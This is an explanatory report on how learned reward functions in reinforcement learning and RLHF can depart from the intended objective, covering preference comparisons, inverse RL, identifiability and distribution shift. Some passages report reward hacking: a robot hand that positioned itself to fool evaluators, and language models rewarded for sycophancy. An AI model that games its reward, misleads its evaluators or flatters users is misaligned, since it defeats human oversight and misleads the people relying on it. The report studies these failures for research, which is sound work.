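# Learned reward functions in reinforcement learning and how closely they match the intended objective

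## What a learned reward is and where it can depart from the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In a board game, the designer can compute it from the rules, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Most other tasks have no such rule, so designers often train a neural network to produce the number. People judge samples of behaviour, the network learns to predict their judgements, and the agent learns to behave in ways the network scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this method works on Atari games and simulated robots. Developers of large language models later adopted it under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

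The *intended objective* is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it down. The *true reward* is the function that would express that objective exactly, and nobody has it outside artificial experiments. A *proxy reward* is any function the agent optimises in place of the true reward. It may be a formula that somebody wrote or a *reward network*, which people working on language models call a reward model.

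### One household task

Suppose a robot has to deal with a dirty mug. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot is, what it holds, and which doors are open. An *action* is one thing it can do next, such as rolling a metre forward or opening its gripper. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions. It often assigns them probabilities, such as a 90% chance of turning left when the robot is in the hall holding a mug. The *dynamics* include the rules that determine the next state, for example that a mug falls when the gripper opens and that a locked dishwasher stays shut. They also include the states in which a run can start.

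The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Loading the dishwasher earns 1 at the third step, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. Leaving the mug on the counter earns 0.5 at the first step, so its return is 0.5. *Regret* is the true return lost by following a policy instead of the best one, so a robot that always uses the counter has a regret of 0.31.

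A reward is a score for what the agent did and does not include the correct action. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares this with a child learning to ride a bicycle, who finds out that falling is bad but is never told the correct handlebar angle. The reward is the agent's only information about the purpose of the task, so an error in it matters a great deal.

### Why designers learn a reward

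It is hard to write a reward function for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which are examples from Christiano and colleagues. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and there is no obvious way to define "clean" in terms of camera pixels. But people can recognise a clean table, and they can recognise good movement even in a robot whose body is too unlike theirs for them to demonstrate it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) write in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images usually requires a learned reward.

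Designers who write a reward formula by hand mostly adjust it by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published rewards for self-driving cars and drew on designers' accounts of how they arrived at the rewards in eight publications. All eight started with a weighted sum of features and adjusted it until the learned policy satisfied the designers. This tuning checks the formula only in the situations they tried. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) concludes that a written reward is best treated as evidence of what the designer wants, read in the context of the scenarios the designer had in mind. In a scenario the designer didn't consider, such as a new type of terrain, the same formula may produce unintended behaviour.

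Carefully designed benchmark rewards have the same weakness. HumanoidBench is a suite of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, each with a hand-designed reward. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of that reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors. But two hand-scripted policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, earned comparable reward on the walking and crawling tasks, and that result doesn't depend on the raters' judgment.

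A learned reward is still a proxy, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) treats written and learned rewards alike. In one of its cases, a traffic simulator, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. When cars drive the way people ordinarily do, higher speed goes with shorter commutes, so the proxy is sensible. Under the paper's definition, a proxy only has to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, so the two can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches.

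### Three places, two reward functions

Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach three places. The user ranks them A, B, C, but the agent learns the ranking A, C, B. The mug and the numbers below were added to their example for illustration.

| Place | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: in the dishwasher | 1 | 1 |
| B: on the counter | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: in the cupboard, still dirty | 0 | 0.5 |

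Suppose all three places are one move away, so that discounting doesn't affect the comparison. An agent that can reach A goes there under either column and collects the full true reward. Its regret is zero, and an observer couldn't tell which column it had trained on. Locking the dishwasher makes A unreachable, which changes the dynamics but not the reward network. The best remaining choice is B, worth 0.5, but an agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, which is worth nothing. Its regret is 0.5, all the true reward still available.

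How could the learned column have come out wrong? There are several ways, and they call for different remedies.

### Between the goal and the feedback

Suppose people judge the robot's work from photographs of the kitchen. A bare counter looks tidier than a counter with a mug on it, so they rank C above B. A network that reproduces their judgement perfectly will then output the wrong column, and training it on more photographs judged the same way will not correct the error.

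*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged two-dimensional renderings of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the evaluators and the object, because from their angle this looked the same as reaching for it. Giving evaluators more time doesn't always solve the problem. In another study the paper cites, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

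Comparisons can also favor the action with the lower average value. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always scores plain actions 1. The evaluator scores subtle actions 10 after noticing their value, which happens 40% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The plain action wins 60% of the comparisons, although the evaluator's own scores for the subtle one average 4.

The usual worry with language models is that people reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts with a total of 1,604 participants. Participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality than unflattering ones, but the flattering answers left them less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% for hypothetical conflicts and 10% for their own. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026)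 compares one model under different standing instructions. When a simulated user argued for a wrong answer to factual questions, the model was right 81.9% of the time if instructed to put accuracy above agreement and 59.6% without that instruction. In separate conversations and writing tasks, people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, so a reward network fitted to those ratings would score it lower.

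The evidence that people reward flattery is mixed, though. The two versions that Naveed and Fain instructed to flatter earned no significantly better ratings than the uninstructed one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot with extra sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Many comparisons were ties, and the widest margins were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. These results may fit together if people mark an assistant down for contradicting them but give little extra credit for more flattery than they are used to. The uninstructed model in Naveed and Fain's study already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. If so, the feedback departs from the goal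 only in some cases, and a designer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed penalty for flattery.

### Between the feedback and the network

Now suppose that every judgement is sound. People have compared A with B and A with C, and chosen A each time, but nobody has compared B with C. The learned column fits this feedback perfectly, since 1 is more than both 0 and 0.5. The network still has to output values for B and C, and which is higher depends on chance details of training. Here more feedback does help, because a few comparisons of B with C would correct the order. Casper and colleagues point out that other ambiguities remain however much data is collected.

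A network can also get the right answers from the wrong feature, and length is a typical case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model may learn that length predicts preference. If people in the data liked longer answers because those answers said more, word count will predict many of their choices.

The network also has to fit the judgements of people who disagree. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three RLHF projects, between pairs of annotators and between annotators and researchers. A single score per answer cannot satisfy two people who want opposite things. Current methods mostly treat the disagreement as noise and fit the majority's preferences, so the network can depart from what a particular person wants even when that person labelled every example with care.

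### Between familiar behaviour and what the agent finds

A reward network learns from a sample of behaviour, often produced by an earlier version of the agent. Training then shifts the agent's behaviour toward whatever the network scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that the error that matters from then on is the network's error on the option the agent picks, which can be far larger than the average error.

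Suppose there are 100 ways to put a mug away, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The network scores 99 of them exactly right but gives a score of 2 to a bad one whose true reward is 0. Its average error is only 0.02, yet an agent that maximises the score chooses the bad way every time. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they use the term overoptimisation when further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

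The network is now applied to a different mix of situations from the one it was trained on, a change called *distribution shift*. Suppose 2% of the training runs ended at the cupboard, and the network scores every run that ends there wrongly and all others correctly. It then scores 98% of the training runs correctly. If the trained agent ends 60% of its runs at the cupboard, the network scores only 40% of the agent's runs correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this difference in predictive quality the reward-model generalisation gap. The gap is smaller when the training data have good *coverage*, meaning that they represent much of what the agent might later do.

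Some shifts come from the environment, like the locked dishwasher. *GIFT* (2026), on robots that must adapt to new situations, points out that standard reward learning assumes that behaviour has the same distribution in training and in use, and that a learned reward may assign arbitrary values to states it has never covered. Optimisation adds another, less random shift. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, it drives the policy towards outputs that were rare in the network's training data. The network's errors on those outputs help determine where the policy goes, and testing the network on held-out samples of the old behaviour will not reveal them, however many samples there are.

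### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Two quantities recur in work on this problem. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. Laidlaw and colleagues write it as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t),

where γ is the discount factor and the factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, take a robot that starts in the hall, moves to the kitchen and stays there for good. The pair "hall, move to kitchen" gets 0.1 and the pair "kitchen, stay" gets 0.9. If the kitchen pays 1 per step and the hall pays 0, the average reward under this measure is 0.9, and that average is exactly the policy's return, multiplied by (1 − γ). So the occupancy measure contains everything about a policy that its return depends on. It also shows differences that a list of action choices can hide.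 A second robot that makes one different turn in the hall and then stays in the cellar shares none of the first robot's occupancy.

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) writes it out as a sum over outcomes:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

Divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If a robot used to choose evenly between two places and now chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If it now always picks the same place, the divergence is 0.69 nats. Swapping P and Q in the 90/10 case gives 0.51 nats, because the divergence depends on the order of its arguments.

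RLHF commonly penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The agent maximises the learned reward minus λ times its KL divergence from that reference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this setup to trace a single error from the people giving feedback, through the fitted reward, to the final policy. If the error shifts the reward difference between two responses by Δr, it changes their relative odds under the optimal policy by a factor of exp(Δr/λ).

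If the dishwasher in the mug example is locked again and the reference policy chooses evenly between B and C, then with λ = 0.5 the agent picks the cupboard 73% of the time under the learned reward, compared with 27% under the true reward. With λ = 0.1, the figures are 99.3% and 0.7%.

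## Training the reward network

To train a reward network, a designer needs evidence of what good behaviour is. Usually, people provide it by judging which of two pieces of behaviour is better. They can also demonstrate the task, or mark finished attempts as successes or failures. If a program can score an agent's results, the designer can train agents on the network's reward, score them with the program, and use the scores to adjust the network.

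### Comparisons between clips

The comparison procedure in its modern form comes from Christiano and colleagues. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to collect more of the reward that the network currently predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from those runs, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
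3. A second training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The network assigns a reward to every step of a clip. Write R₁ and R₂ for the sums over the two clips. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns these sums into a predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1:

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

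If the estimated rewards sum to 2 for one clip and 1 for another, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e² / (e² + e), or 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training then reduces a loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ · ln P(1 over 2) + μ₂ · ln P(2 over 1)].

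Here μ₁ is 1 if the person chose clip 1 and 0 if they chose clip 2, μ₂ is the reverse, and both are one half for a tie. The program discards "can't tell" answers. In the 73% case, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2. A surprising answer also changes the network more. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment, pushes the two sums further apart with a strength of 0.27 if the person chose clip 1, and closer together with a strength of 0.73 if they chose clip 2.

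The formula depends only on the difference between the sums. Sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so the comparisons don't show whether either clip is good in absolute terms. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the network's output to have an average of zero before using it to train the agent.

People also make mistakes when they compare options. If the two sums differ by 10, the plain formula gives the option with the lower sum almost no chance of being chosen, so choosing it once by mistake adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, so the same mistake adds only about 3.

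"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also trains three reward networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averages their rewards. People are then shown the pairs of clips on which the three networks disagree most. Choosing pairs this way is meant to save effort, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

### What the comparisons achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method mostly on benchmarks with a known true reward, which they hid from the agent. The feedback came mostly from contractors who had short written instructions. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were asked to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further right, and to use height as the tiebreaker. So the contractors were applying an objective that someone had already written down.

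The experimenters removed a penalty for large motor torques from the benchmarks' original robot rewards because people can't see torque in a video. Outside a benchmark, nobody would adjust the goal this way, and the learned reward would miss any part of the goal that doesn't show in the clips.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task came close to those trained on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as comparisons a program generated from the true reward to equally useful. Human feedback did clearly better only on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips with the robot standing upright.

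Experiments on seven Atari games used 5,500 human comparisons per game and had more mixed results. With 3,300 program-generated comparisons, agents matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but did not reach that level. On Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

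The method also produced behaviour for which no reward formula existed. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took Christiano and colleagues less than an hour to make. The cost was modest even in 2017. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for one Atari agent.

The experimenters had to keep collecting comparisons while the agent trained. When they collected them all at the beginning, the network captured only part of the true reward because of the distribution shift described earlier. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

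These results all concern the agent that trained alongside the network. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) repeat the same steps in turn and ask whether the finished reward can also train a new agent. A later section covers that question.

Comparisons suit tasks that people can judge but can't demonstrate or score, which includes much of what they want from a chatbot.

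### Reward networks for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard design for a reward network. The developer adds one small layer to a language model. The model processes a prompt and an answer as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an internal vector at each one. The added layer converts the last token's vector into a single number, the reward for the whole answer. To train the network, the developer uses the model to score the chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between the scores. Developers usually make only one pass through the data because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

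The main change from the robot experiments is that the network gives one score per answer, whereas Christiano and colleagues' network gave one score per step. The formula is otherwise the same.

Annotators sometimes rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Nine answers yield 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. Shuffling these pairs into the data as if they were independent makes the network overfit, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

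Annotators can also record how much better an answer is, but most developers discard this information. Meta used it for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the difference in rewards. Suppose an annotator rates two answers 5 and 2, a margin of 3, and the network's rewards differ by 1. The margin raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13, so training has a much stronger effect on widening the gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

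Without a margin, the size of a reward gap reflects how consistently people choose one answer, not how strongly they prefer it. If 95% of annotators prefer slightly neater formatting, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. If only 60% notice and prefer the answer that avoids a serious mistake, the gap is 0.4, so an agent trained on these rewards gains more from neater formatting than from avoiding the mistake.

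A developer can also skip the extra layer and prompt an existing language model to act as a judge. According to Lambert, such judges tend to score below dedicated reward models on reward model benchmarks, but developers widely use them to produce preference data because they cost less than human annotators.

By 2026 the reward network was one part of a longer training process. DeepSeek's R1 recipe, which Lambert calls the clearest published example for a reasoning model, does most of its reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It uses preference-trained reward models only in the last stage, alongside more checkable problems. Several newer recipes first train specialist models for separate domains (nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4), then train a single model to reproduce what the specialists do.

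### Demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, as the next section discusses, so the method needs a rule for choosing between them. One family of methods picks the reward under which the expert outperforms every alternative by the widest margin. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes this approach as highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the others. The best-known method for other cases is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008).

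The method describes each trajectory, meaning each complete run, by a list of features such as distance on motorways or number of turns. It then looks for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average features match the expert's. Many distributions do, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which makes it "as random as possible otherwise", in the words of *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). The answer always has the form

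P(ξ) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Z(w),

where ξ is a trajectory, f(ξ) its features and w a list of weights. The product w · f(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over every possible trajectory.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two options to many. It treats a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the expert could have taken, whereas a comparison is a choice between two clips. With only two possible trajectories, the formulas are identical.

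The algorithm chooses the weights that make the expert's trajectories most probable. The gradient is the expert's average features minus the average features that the model currently predicts. Suppose a driver can reach the airport by motorway or by back streets, and the single feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the streets. The driver takes the motorway 80% of the time. With w = 0 the model predicts 50%, so the gradient is 0.3 and the weight increases. At w = 1.39 the model also predicts 80%, and the gradient is zero. If the driver had taken the motorway every time, the weight would have grown forever, so in practice training needs some way to limit it, such as a penalty on large weights.

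Z(w) is difficult to compute because it is a sum over all possible trajectories, and a robot with four possible moves at each of 20 steps has about a trillion of them. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how to avoid listing them. Since the next state depends only on the current state and action, an algorithm can build up the sum one step at a time, working forwards and backwards through the run. This requires a model of the dynamics, which the comparison method doesn't need.

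Randomness in the environment causes a subtler problem. The formula ranks trajectories by reward alone, so if a gust of wind carries a drone to its target, the formula counts the gust almost as if it were the drone's choice. A later version, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, corrects this problem, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls one of the original's main theoretical drawbacks.

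Road navigation suits the method because the map supplies the dynamics and everyday driving provides plenty of demonstrations. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. Its model could predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself from the first part of a trip. The model learned weights for properties such as road type and number of lanes, so it could also score roads that none of the drivers had used.

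Fitting a weighted sum of features requires somebody to have chosen the right features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that computes the reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the error signal is still the difference between the expert's average features and the model's, and that backpropagation passes it into the network's weights. The network matched earlier methods on an existing benchmark and beat them on a new one, where the true reward depended on interactions between features. However, gradient methods are no longer guaranteed to find the best weights, as they are with a weighted sum, where any local optimum is also the best overall.

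Demonstrations are useful when people can do the task well and the dynamics are known or easy to simulate. They work less well when the expert has habits that don't serve the task. If taxi drivers avoid a street only because it used to have roadworks, the learned reward for using that street will be too low. The report later discusses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, alongside the tests on new agents. It also discusses rewards learned from several types of feedback.

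### Scores and success labels

A reward network can be trained on scores that people give to individual clips or on their comparisons between clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. To remove human inconsistency, they also trained one network to predict the exact true reward of each clip and another using only which clip had the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, the comparison network did much better despite having less information, probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which made the exact numbers hard to fit. On Atari, where clipping had mostly reduced the rewards to their sign, neither network was consistently better.

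Success labels avoid the problem of scale because they have only two values. The network outputs a probability p that an attempt succeeded, and the loss is −ln p for a success and −ln(1 − p) for a failure. Each attempt gets its own label, so it doesn't have to be compared with another attempt. However, the label records only whether the attempt succeeded. In the mug example, it would record that the robot reached the dishwasher but not that it broke plates on the way.

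Language model researchers call a network of this kind an *outcome reward model*. Lambert describes it as usually outputting a probability at every token of a solution, with every token given the same label, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out is therefore labeled correct throughout. A *process reward model* gets a separate label for each step of the reasoning, typically correct, neutral or incorrect, so it can learn to catch both mistakes, but it needs many more labels. Since the labels only record whether a step is correct, a series of true but useless steps can still score well.

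The designer must also decide how to combine the step scores into one reward, and this can change which solution gets the higher reward. Suppose one solution has step probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another has 0.6 for each of its three steps. The first has the higher average (0.67 against 0.60), but the second has the higher minimum (0.6 against 0.2) and the higher product (0.22 against 0.16). If one bad step ruins a proof, the average is the wrong choice even if the network scores every step accurately.

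Success classifiers are useful when people agree on what success is but no program can check it efficiently, or when the designer wants to score half-finished work. If a program can check every attempt during training, the designer can use that check as the reward, and a network that imitates it would only add errors.

### Training the reward through the agent

When a program can score the results, there is still a reason to learn a different reward. The score may be a poor teacher. It may come too rarely, or the agent may be too limited to make use of it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a definition. Take a particular agent, with its learning algorithm and its lifespan, a collection of environments, and a function F that scores a whole lifetime. The *optimal reward problem* is to find

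r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F over the lifetimes of agents that learn from r.

This setup doesn't require r to resemble F. Since F's own reward is one of the candidates, the best candidate does at least as well on average. In their experiments, the improvement can be surprisingly large.

In one experiment, an agent looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it stands on the same square. It learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model predicts from the current observation alone, which leaves out relevant information about where the agent has already looked. The score is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The experimenters tried rewards with two parts, one for eating and one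 for taking actions the agent hadn't recently taken in the same place.

| Weight on eating | Weight on untried actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 (random behaviour) | 60.5 |
| 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent given the true reward (first row) did far worse than one acting at random. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. The best-performing reward gave most of its weight to something the designer didn't care about, and it kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor.

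Designers have long added bonuses to help agents learn, and one kind, called shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Singh and colleagues argue that this is the wrong property for a limited agent. The worm hunter can't carry out the best policy for the true reward, so a useful reward has to favor a different policy.

They found their rewards by trying a great many candidates, as many as 54,000 in another experiment. That is hopeless for a neural network with thousands of weights. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, used gradients instead. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and η for the reward network's weights. The agent updates θ to θ′ using the learned reward, and θ′ therefore depends on η. By the chain rule,

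change in true return per change in η = (change in true return per change in θ′) × (change in θ′ per change in η).

A small example with made-up numbers shows how it works. A new agent chooses between the dishwasher, with a true reward of 1, and the cupboard, with a true reward of 0. It picks the dishwasher with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, which gives 50%. The reward network outputs η for the dishwasher and 0 for the cupboard, and η also starts at 0. The expected learned reward rises by 0.25η per unit of θ, so an update with a step size of 4 moves θ from 0 to θ′ = η. Raising η therefore raises θ′ by the same amount. The expected true reward rises by 0.25 per unit of θ′, so it rises by 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 per unit of η, and η should go up. If the designer's algorithm also uses a step size of 4, η becomes 1, and the next new agent will choose the dishwasher 73% of the time after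 a single update.

In the 2018 version, the agent learned from the sum of the true reward and the learned one. Zheng, Oh and Singh compared it with an agent trained only on the game score in 15 Atari games, and the learned reward helped in most. The comparison somewhat favors the learned reward, because they searched over its settings and reported the best results but ran the ordinary agent on its standard settings.

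### Rewards for a whole lifetime

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went further and trained agents on the learned reward alone. They also judged the reward by an agent's entire lifetime, which covers many attempts, or episodes, at a task. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw a task at random and create an agent with a random policy.
2. Let the agent act and update its policy five times, using only the learned reward.
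3. Work out how a small change in the reward network's weights would have altered those five updates and, through them, the true return over the rest of the lifetime. Move the weights in the direction that raises it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the lifetime ends, then start again with a new task and a new agent.

The gradient in step 3 is the average of

G · ∇θ log π(a | s) · ∇η θ,

where G is the true return over the rest of the lifetime. The middle term is the change in the policy that makes action a more likely in state s, and the last is the effect of the reward weights on the policy. A full calculation would have to go back through every update in a lifetime, and there can be thousands. The researchers cut it off after five and used a second network to estimate the true return still to come. Training the reward took 200,000 updates, each averaged over 64 lifetimes.

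The reward network's memory covers the agent's whole lifetime, which turned out to be crucial. In the Random ABC task, the agent enters a small room with three objects, and the episode ends when it reaches one. A is worth between −1 and 1, B is never worth more than 0, and C is worth between 0 and 0.5. These values stay fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes. The learned reward led new agents to A and C in the first few episodes and then to whichever had been worth more, and it discouraged them from choosing B throughout. This came close to the best strategy the researchers could write by hand. In a harder task, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents trained with the true reward never learned to open one, but agents trained with the learned reward did nearly as well as possible.

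In a third task, objects A and C were worth 1 and −1 and swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network started to output negative rewards for what the agent was doing, although the agent was still collecting the object worth 1, so the learned reward differed sharply from the true one. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted faster when the swap came.

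Testing whether a reward is close to the true one and testing whether it trains a good agent can give opposite results. In the worm experiment, the true reward would pass the first test perfectly, but training on it produced about one worm. Human feedback can show the same effect on a smaller scale. In the driving game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes by accident, so it seldom earns the true reward. Christiano and colleagues found that their contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting agent beat the one trained on the game's own score.

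The outer loop doesn't help a designer who doesn't know how to write down the goal, because step 3 requires the true return. It suits simulators and games, where a score exists but is hard for an agent to learn from.

How useful a reward function is also depends on the agent learning from it. The best worm reward gives 0.147 for eating a worm and up to 0.989 for an action the agent hasn't tried lately. A more capable agent that could see the worms would still get most of its reward from novelty, and might well eat less than if it had trained on the true reward. Singh and colleagues didn't test this, but they say that an agent with enough time and a good enough algorithm could learn the best policy from the true reward.

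Zheng and colleagues found that their learned rewards also worked for different learners. A reward learned from one type of agent could train agents that used another algorithm, Q-learning, and agents that could also move diagonally. They compared the learned reward with RL², which transfers a trained policy instead of a reward. RL² did better while the controls stayed the same, since its agents already knew how to navigate. When the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, the transferred policies did badly but the learned reward still worked, because it depends on where the agent ends up and not on which action got it there. All these transfer tests took place in Random ABC, a five-by-five room with three objects, and none of the new learners was much more capable than the old ones.

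## What the feedback leaves undetermined

Even unlimited feedback from one kitchen would leave parts of the reward unknown, because no learner can distinguish between two rewards that would lead a person to give exactly the same feedback. For example, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. A reward is *identifiable* from a given kind of feedback if an unlimited amount of that feedback would determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of the reward the common kinds of feedback leave undetermined.

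### Different rewards, same behaviour

Andrew Ng and colleagues described the best-known source of ambiguity, *potential shaping*, in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

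The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, because the final state's potential is defined as zero if the run ends, and discounting shrinks the last term to zero if it doesn't. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

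For example, let γ be 0.9, and give the kitchen a potential of 10 and everywhere else zero. The robot earns 9 extra for entering the kitchen and loses 10 for leaving it. If it leaves on the next step, the loss is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the time of entry, and the two cancel. If it stays longer, it loses 1 for each extra step, and the discounted total is still zero.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, unless training includes a KL penalty. With a penalty, multiplying the reward by five has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight λ by five.

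Two more changes to the reward function cannot be detected from demonstrations. If no run can reach the cellar, rewards there can take any value. And if an action has several possible results, the rewards for those results can change as long as their average stays the same, because only the average affects which policy is best. For example, if a push shuts the dishwasher half the time, rewards of 1 for shut and 0 for open have the same average as rewards of 3 and −2. Skalse and colleagues call this second change S′-redistribution, shortened here to "redistribution".

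Their theorems give the ambiguity that remains with unlimited data:

| Feedback | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Runs by an expert who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the expert's actions the best ones in the states visited |
| Runs by an expert who acts with some randomness | Shaping, redistribution, unreachable states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potential at every start, unreachable states |
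| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only moves that can never happen |

The almost perfect result for clip comparisons in the last row assumes that people compare clips of every length, including a single step against an empty clip. If all the clips have the same length, adding 1 to the reward at every step changes no comparison. This is harmless when every run lasts equally long, but not when the robot can end a run by finishing the job. With the extra 1, loading the dishwasher at the third step would return 0.81 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 3.52, while wandering around forever would return 10.

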